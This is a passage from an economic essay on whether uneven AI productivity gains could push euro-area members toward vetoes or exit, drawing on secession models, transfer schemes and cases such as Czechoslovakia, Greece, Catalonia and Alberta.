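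A levy on AI companies is appealing because it would take the money from where the gains are. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI companies might pay the US government about 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model. The European Commission did not include such a levy among the revenue sources it proposed for the EU in July 2025. The closest was a flat yearly fee, capped at 750,000 euros, on companies with sales above 100 million euros. Because the fee does not depend on AI profits, a large software company would pay the same as a large supermarket chain.

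A levy on AI spending would also raise little. If euro area customers spent 100 billion euros a year on AI, a 3 per cent levy would bring in 3 billion. A transfer on the large-gap scale, at 3 per cent of joint income, would cost the euro area about 480 billion. To raise that much, governments would have to tax AI profits, most of which arise outside Europe. Europe also hosts less than 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity, and taxing that capacity would encourage owners to build elsewhere. A tax on the use of AI would discourage adoption, most of all in low-wage members, where firms gain the least from adopting it.

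The EU's existing regional funds come closer than any of the four to addressing a lasting gap. They pay according to regional income relative to the EU average, with the most generous terms for regions below 75 per cent. A slow member at 88 per cent would fall into the middle group. But officials set the allocations only once every seven years, using figures already several years old, and every government has to agree to the total. The Council of the EU (2026) states in its draft for the current round that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

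### Moral hazard and dependence

One of critics' main worries about transfers is moral hazard, since a government paid for being behind has less reason to catch up. The size of the effect depends on the formula. If the transfer always halves the income gap, a slow member that raises its income by 1 unit loses a quarter of a unit in payments, which is a mild penalty.

Canada's equalisation formula is harsher on governments, because when a small province enlarges its tax base enough that it could raise another dollar, it loses nearly a dollar in payments. Critics have long argued that Quebec sells its hydroelectric power cheaply in part because higher profits would reduce the payments it receives. The formula partly addresses this by counting only half of resource revenue.

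Farhi and Werning accept that insurance weakens incentives. In an extension of their model, members can influence how likely a bad outcome is, and the best scheme balances insurance against incentives. It still provides more insurance to countries inside a currency union than to those outside, because each payment is worth more to a country in the union.

A better formula would base transfers on things that governments can't easily change. For example, it could use each member's mix of industries in 2020 to estimate its likely gain from AI, and ignore what happens afterwards. A slow member that did better than predicted would keep all of the extra gain. But the formula would also keep paying a member that no longer needed help, and would miss one that fell behind for other reasons.

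Attaching conditions to transfers is the other usual answer. BST Europe's *The devil is in the budget* argues that conditions work best for countries that get more from the EU budget than they put in, because a net payer may prefer to keep its money at home and avoid the conditions. The slow member would be a net receiver, so conditions should work there. Spain's experience with the recovery fund is encouraging. It promised a labour reform as part of its plan and passed one in December 2021, and the share of employees on temporary contracts fell from about a quarter to about a sixth. The EU's conditions were probably not the only cause, though, because Spanish governments had been trying to reduce temporary employment for decades.

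The second worry is that payments never end, and southern Italy is the standard example. A transfer may even help to keep a region behind. If the slow member has full employment and receives 6.8 per cent of its income from outside, its people will spend much of that money on local services, which draws workers away from export firms. Foreign lending may have had the same effect in southern Europe before 2008. Farhi and Werning's scheme is meant to create this extra demand in a slump, but without a slump the demand shrinks the industries that would otherwise be learning to use AI.

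Transfers for investment avoid some of this. Ireland received net EU payments worth about 6 per cent of its national income in the early 1990s, spent much of them on roads, training and colleges, and has been a net payer since the mid-2010s. It also had low company taxes and steady American investment, so its experience is better evidence that dependence can be avoided than that any particular policy works.

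The United States has tried to spread the AI industry itself to more places. Muro and Liu's *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy* (2021) urged Congress to fund technology hubs in five to ten new places, so that AI firms would be less concentrated in a few cities. The following year Congress authorised $10 billion for regional hubs, but it provided only about $500 million in the first round.

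## Why members stay or leave

The transfer schemes now on offer would leave most of a large AI gap in place. The last step of the argument is that members would then leave the union or block its decisions. "Instability" covers both outcomes and a milder one, economic strain, in which a member has high unemployment or stagnant pay but carries on as before. Greece had extreme strain after 2010 but kept the euro. EU governments blocked one another's budget plans in November 2026 with hardly any AI gap between them. Exit, which means a new currency or a new state, is much rarer.

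### Two models of separation

Economists have modelled why regions stay in a common state, and the same reasoning applies to currency unions. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, weigh the savings from sharing a government against the disadvantage of having policies that suit other people better. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, illustrates this trade-off with three regions of equal size, called North, Centre and South.

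Suppose the fixed cost of a government is 6 per person if a region pays it alone and 2 if North, Centre and South share it. Most voters prefer the Centre's kind of government to either North's or South's, so the union adopts it. If people in North and South would each pay 5 to be rid of it, they will accept the extra cost of 4 and govern themselves separately. They each gain 1, but people in the Centre lose 4, so the three regions together are worse off.

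The Centre could prevent this by paying the other two regions 1.5 each. But they would have to trust it to keep paying after they had given up the chance to leave, and borders are harder to change than budgets. Spolaore's example of a solution is the German-speaking province of Bolzano. Under a 1971 treaty with Austria, Italy gave the province more autonomy and agreed to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. Haimanko, Le Breton and Weber (2003), in *Transfers in a Polarized Country*, find that where citizens' preferences are highly polarised, only payments between regions can remove the threat of secession.

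Payments from rich to poor regions work differently, because the poor regions may not be the discontented ones. Bolton and Roland (1997), in *The Breakup of Nations*, study regions that differ only in their incomes. Spolaore sorts the incentives in their model into three effects:

- **Tax base.** With a common tax of 20 per cent and equal spending per person, the fast member in the large-gap case would gain 3 by leaving, and the slow member would lose 3.
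- **Political control.** Each region's typical voter wants a somewhat different level of tax and spending from the union's typical voter. This is a reason to leave for rich and poor regions alike.
- **Efficiency.** Separation makes every region poorer, which is a reason to stay.

A rich region therefore has two reasons to leave and one to stay. In Bolton and Roland's model, no region has an incentive to separate if workers and capital can move freely, but most euro area workers stay in their own countries.

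### A condition for leaving

The two models reduce to one condition. A member leaves if

*T* + *H* > *G* + *X*

- *T* is what the member pays to the others, minus what it receives.
- *H* is the cost to it of common policies that do not suit it, such as a wrong interest rate or laws its voters dislike.
- *G* is the gain from membership.
- *X* is the cost of exit itself, spread over the years that follow. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a one-off loss of a fifth of a year's income is equivalent to losing 0.6 per cent of income every year.

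For EU members, most of *G* comes from the single market. Thierry Mayer, Vincent Vicard and Soledad Zignago estimated in 2019 that European trade integration makes the average member 4.4 per cent better off. The same year, Jan in 't Veld of the European Commission put the single market's effect at 8 to 9 per cent of GDP. A member that left the euro but kept full access to the single market would lose much less.

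The hardest term to estimate is *H*. By the earlier calculation with strong trade links, a common rate 1.2 points too high would leave the slow member's output about 1.5 per cent short in the worst year. The fast member would have a boom of the same size, which costs it less, perhaps 0.5 per cent. In the large-gap case, with all figures as a percentage of the member's own income each year:

| | *T* | *H* | *T* + *H* | *G* | Result before exit costs |
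|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast member, pays what Germany pays now | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 to 8.5 | Stays |
| Fast member, pays to halve the gap | 5.4 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 4.4 to 8.5 | Unclear |
| Slow member, receives what Greece receives now | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.4 to 8.5 | Stays |
| Slow member, receives nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 to 8.5 | Stays |

Only the fast member comes close to leaving, and only if the union makes it pay for a large transfer. If the slow member had just a fifth of the population, the fast member's payment would fall to 2.1 per cent, and the fast member would stay under either estimate of *G*. In the small-gap case, no term on the left-hand side exceeds about 0.5.

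The fast member might also find a cheaper way to leave. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in most of the single market without being in the EU, and they pay little for it. A rich member that left on the same terms would keep most of *G* and avoid most of *T*, but the countries it had stopped paying would have to agree to those terms.

A government needs much less reason to veto a proposal than to leave the union. It keeps its access to the single market after a veto, so it need only weigh what it would lose from the proposal against what it would gain. If the union asked the member with faster AI productivity growth for 1 per cent of its income, that member would have reason to refuse but not to leave. Uneven AI gains are therefore far more likely to lead to blocked decisions than to exit.

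The table leaves out how much people care about governing themselves. Britain paid about 0.4 per cent of its GDP to the EU, net, before it left in 2020, and its budget watchdog estimates that leaving will lower productivity by 4 per cent in the long run. Anyone judging by money alone would have expected Britain to stay. Voters who believed such forecasts and still chose to leave must have valued control over laws and immigration at more than 3 per cent of their income, though many other leave voters did not believe the forecasts.

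### Break-ups and near break-ups

| | Who paid | Main complaint | Cost of exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1993 | Czechs subsidised Slovaks | Pace of market reform | Low | Two states, two currencies |
| Rouble zone, 1992–93 | Russia lent to the other republics | Inflation | Low | Nearly all had their own money by 1994 |
| Greece, 2015 | Other members lent to Greece | Budget cuts | Very high | Greece kept the euro |
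| Catalonia, 2017 | Catalans paid 5 to 8 per cent of their GDP | Money, language, autonomy | High | Still in Spain |
| Alberta, 2026 | Albertans paid over 4 per cent of their GDP | Federal energy policy, money | High | Three-quarters voted against separation |

Czech and Slovak leaders dissolved their federation on 1 January 1993, although polls showed that most people in both halves wanted to keep it. They planned to share the currency for at least six months, but the arrangement lasted 38 days. Unemployment was about 10 per cent in Slovakia and 3 per cent in the Czech lands, and Slovakia had just lost its subsidies, so people expected a Slovak devaluation and moved money to Czech banks. Officials had secretly prepared paper stamps to stick on the old banknotes, and the changeover took a few days. It went smoothly partly because the two countries had little foreign debt and limited the movement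 of money abroad.

The rouble zone, by contrast, failed because each republic had a reason to create too much credit. After the Soviet Union dissolved, only Russia could print banknotes, but every republic's central bank could still create credit in roubles. A republic with 5 per cent of the zone's economy could create 100 roubles of credit and buy 100 roubles of goods, while the others bore about 95 per cent of the resulting inflation. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, and Estonia left that June. In July 1993 Russia withdrew the old notes, which pushed most of the remaining republics out. The euro area avoids this problem because the ECB decides how much money national central banks create.

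Catalonia and Alberta are the closest parallels to a member whose productivity grows faster than the others', because both pay more into the shared budget than they receive. In *Divided We Stand*, Vanschoonbeek (2020) notes that separatism in developed countries now arises mainly in the richest regions. In Belgium, Flanders was long poorer than Wallonia and became strongly separatist only as it overtook Wallonia after the Second World War.

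In October 2017, Catalonia held an independence referendum that Spain's courts had banned. Ninety per cent of those who took part voted for independence, but turnout was only about 43 per cent. Within days the region's two largest banks moved their legal seats elsewhere in Spain, because an independent Catalonia would have been outside the EU and its banks would have lost access to the ECB. The separatist parties lost their majority in the Catalan parliament in 2024.

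Alberta voted on 19 October 2026 on whether to begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. Separatists argued that Ottawa uses the province's oil wealth to subsidise the rest of Canada. The Fraser Institute, a think tank that favours lower taxes, puts Albertans' net payments at about 245 billion Canadian dollars from 2007 to 2022. Turnout was about 70 per cent, and 74.9 per cent voted against (Tarasick, *Albertans strike down proposal for separation*, 2026). Premier Danielle Smith has promised not to hold another vote on separation while in office (BNN Bloomberg, *‘I will honour this mandate’*, 2026).

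Alberta's separatist leaders intend to carry on after losing the referendum and might form a new party, according to ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). Separatist parties used to get 1 or 2 per cent of the vote. In the early count, Albertans were also rejecting a proposal to opt out of federal programmes and keep the federal money (Cournoyer, 2026, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*).

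Albertans pay nearly as large a share of their income as the fast member would need to pay to halve the large gap, and most want to stay in Canada. But their money goes to fellow citizens, through federal taxes that nobody has to approve again each year. Dutch or German voters would be paying foreigners, and their parliaments would have to agree to it. Alberta's case shows that payments of this size need not break a federation, but it is much weaker evidence about the euro area.

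### How leaving the euro could start a bank run

The American economist Barry Eichengreen argued in 2007 that a country could hardly leave the euro without causing what he called "the mother of all financial crises". A new currency takes months to prepare, because parliament has to debate it, banks have to rewrite their software and lawyers have to decide which contracts change currency. During those months everybody would know that deposits in the country's banks were about to be converted into a weaker currency, so people would move their money to banks in other member countries. Bondholders would also sell their bonds.

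A bank run can start long before a country decides to leave. If a saver with 10,000 euros thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the country will leave and that the new currency will lose 30 per cent, the expected loss is 30 euros, while a transfer to a foreign bank may cost nothing. Even a small doubt can therefore make it sensible to move the money, and every saver who does so weakens the bank and gives the others more reason to follow.

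Greece came close to leaving the euro in 2015. Deposits fell from about 160 billion euros to about 120 billion in seven months as the new government fought its creditors. At the end of June the ECB stopped raising its emergency lending to Greek banks, and the government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the creditors' terms, and eight days later the government accepted terms that were at least as harsh. Most Greeks wanted to keep the euro throughout. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, had proposed that Greece leave for at least five years, so pressure for exit can also come from creditor countries.

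Capital controls weaken Eichengreen's argument a little. Greece and Cyprus showed that a government can stop a run by closing the banks, and it could use the closure to introduce a new currency. But it would still owe debts in euros. If those debts were 135 per cent of GDP and the new currency lost 30 per cent of its value against the euro, they would rise to about 193 per cent of GDP before any change in prices. If the government converted the debts into the new currency, its lenders would take the loss and might not lend again for years.

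Leaving is least dangerous for members with fast productivity growth, which also have the most to gain from it. If investors expected Germany to bring back the mark, they would move money into German banks rather than out of them. Germany's exports would become more expensive, however, and the Bundesbank's claims on the ECB, around a trillion euros, would lose value against the mark. If the euro fell 20 per cent against the mark, Germany would take a one-off loss of about 200 billion euros, a little over 4 per cent of its GDP.

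Investors charge for the risk of exit before it happens. If they see a 2 per cent chance each year that a member will leave and repay in a currency worth 30 per cent less, they will ask for an extra 0.6 percentage points of interest. This redenomination risk is hard to separate from the risk of ordinary default, but insurance contracts on government bonds can help. Contracts written under the industry's 2014 rules generally pay out if Italy converts its debt into a new national currency and lenders lose by it, while those written under the 2003 rules do not. The price difference between the two measures the fear of exit. It jumped in May 2018, when Italy's incoming coalition considered a way out of the euro in a draft programme.

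A lasting AI gap could sustain some of this risk even if no member plans to leave. The slow member would pay a little more for its loans each year, which would slow its firms further.

### Local decline and votes against the EU

Voters choose the governments that decide whether to block or leave. *The Geography of EU Discontent* (2020), by Lewis Dijkstra, Hugo Poelman and Andrés Rodríguez-Pose, mapped votes for parties opposed to European integration in more than 63,000 electoral districts across the EU. It found that long-term economic and industrial decline, low employment and low levels of education explained most of the pattern. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that British regions where Chinese imports had grown most were more likely to vote to leave the EU. With Massimo Anelli, they found that people in western Europe whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots voted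 more often for the radical right.

These studies concern places and workers that lost ground. In the large-gap case, average income in the slow member still rises by 10 per cent, though voters there may compare themselves with the fast member. The larger danger is probably within each member. A town in the fast member that loses its insurance offices to AI could turn against the EU even while the country pulls ahead, and its votes would go to parties that oppose sending money to anyone else.

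Parties that win such votes have mostly stopped calling for exit. Marine Le Pen campaigned in 2017 to take France out of the euro, lost, and then dropped the idea. Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy once called for the euro area to dissolve. In government, it helped to vote down a reform of the euro area's rescue fund in December 2023, after every other member had ratified it. The reform would have let the fund lend to the authority that closes failing banks, and Italy could block it without making savers lose trust in Italian banks.

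### Voting rules and exit law

Unanimity makes exit less attractive to the fast member because it can veto any increase in what it pays, which keeps *T* small. Under majority voting, the poorer members could outvote it. Most EU laws pass if 55 per cent of governments, representing 65 per cent of the population, support them, but the limit on members' contributions, normally 1.4 per cent of national income, changes only if all governments agree. A transfer of 3 per cent of joint income would require a higher limit.

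Vanschoonbeek's model gives an unexpected reason to keep such limits. People who disagree about what a government should do are less willing to pay for it, so disagreement keeps taxes low, and low taxes give rich regions less reason to leave. By Vanschoonbeek's estimate, Belgium's tax share would be about 30 per cent higher if its people wanted the same policies. In the model, either a tax ceiling or payments to the most discontented regions can fully prevent a breakup, while handing powers to the regions works only in part. *The Break up of Nations*, an earlier version of Bolton and Roland's paper, likewise found that fiscal autonomy might not prevent separation. By this reasoning, the EU's small budget gives the slow member little help but is also one reason the fast member stays.

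Some members can also get round a veto by going ahead without the rest. A group of at least nine EU governments can use the Union's institutions for its own project. When Britain refused to support stricter budget rules in 2011, most of the others signed a separate treaty. In December 2025 leaders agreed to borrow 90 billion euros for Ukraine on terms that exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. A core group could set up a common fund for AI in the same way. But if fast members formed the group, the slow ones would gain nothing, and fast members have little reason to invite countries that expect mainly to receive money.

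The law on leaving also affects whether members stay. Article 50 of the EU treaty lets a member leave the Union after a negotiation that normally lasts up to two years. No article covers leaving only the euro, and the treaties describe conversion to it as irrevocable. The ECB lawyer Phoebus Athanassiou concluded in 2009 that a country could not lawfully leave the euro and stay in the EU. A member with slow productivity growth that wanted only its own currency would therefore risk losing the single market as well. This risk deters exit but does not rule it out, because a desperate government might ignore the law and the other members might find a way to let it stay in the EU.

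Federations have stricter rules on leaving than currency unions do. The US Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869), after the Civil War had settled the matter by force, that a state cannot leave without a revolution or the consent of the other states. In 2016, Germany's constitutional court rejected a Bavarian request for a vote on independence. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a province cannot leave on its own, but that the rest of the country would have to negotiate if a clear majority in the province voted to leave in response to a clear question.

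An American state also has no veto over federal taxes. Social Security and Medicare keep paying benefits when Congress is deadlocked, whereas the EU's budget needs a new unanimous agreement every seven years. A large gap in AI productivity gains between California and Mississippi could cause serious strain, but neither state could turn it into a crisis of the union by leaving or using a veto.

### Foreign AI as a reason to stay together

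AI could also hold members together, as Lagarde argued in a speech in Vienna on 14 September 2026 (Stan, *Lagarde*, 2026). Lagarde expects that within a few years AI will screen goods at borders, dispatch trains and clear bank payments. Most of this AI comes from abroad. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China 35, against one each from France and Britain. A foreign government that threatened to cut off access would have "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe", and could use it in talks on tariffs or digital taxes. Two weeks later Lagarde warned against depending on a switch that someone else controls (Boursorama, *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques*, 2026).

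In Spolaore's model, an outside threat of this kind holds a union together. Defence is a fixed cost that more taxpayers can share, so a greater threat raises the saving from staying. If a government would cost a region 6 per person on its own, sharing it among three regions saves 4. North and South would pay 5 to escape the Centre's policies, so they leave. If the threat raises the cost to 9, sharing saves 6 and they stay. There is some support for this in Alberta, where Donald Trump's trade war and threats to annex Canada helped Prime Minister Mark Carney rally people behind the country, ABC News reports.

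The cost of developing an advanced AI model is also largely fixed, since training costs the same whether 10 million or 350 million people use the model. Suppose a competitive European effort cost 50 billion euros a year. That would be about 0.3 per cent of the euro area's GDP, 4 per cent of the Netherlands' and 20 per cent of Greece's. No small member could pay for it alone. The fast member, which comes closest to leaving, would probably benefit most because its firms rely most on foreign models.

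Data centres fit the argument less well, because a country can build as many as it needs. Lagarde put Europe's investment shortfall over the next ten years at up to 600 billion euros, but private companies could cover much of it without a common budget, and governments would compete to host the data centres. A supplier could also offer some members better terms than others, which would give those members a reason to break with the others.

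A larger home market is a further reason to stay. In August 2026 Lagarde cited research finding that a firm raises its planned AI investment rate by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra percentage point in the share of domestic competitors it believes are investing (Cyprus Mail, *Lagarde says Europe must scale up to revive long-term growth*, 2026). The effect largely stops at national borders. If governments removed the remaining barriers between members, firms in the slow member would face pressure from rivals in the fast one, which would raise the gains from membership and narrow the gap between the two.

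Economic integration makes leaving the EU harder, but it could make leaving a member state easier. Alesina and Spolaore found that the number of countries rises with economic integration, because a small state can prosper if it trades freely with its neighbours. Catalonia would give up much less by leaving Spain if it could be sure of staying in the single market. But it would have to apply to join the EU, and Spain could veto the application.

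Despite the shared interest that Lagarde describes, governments still have to agree, and they dispute, for example, who should supervise capital markets. The EU Inc. company form had better prospects because it is optional. A firm can choose it while every country keeps its own company law, so no government has to give up anything for the others to benefit. Euronews reported that legislators expected to approve the form by the end of the year.
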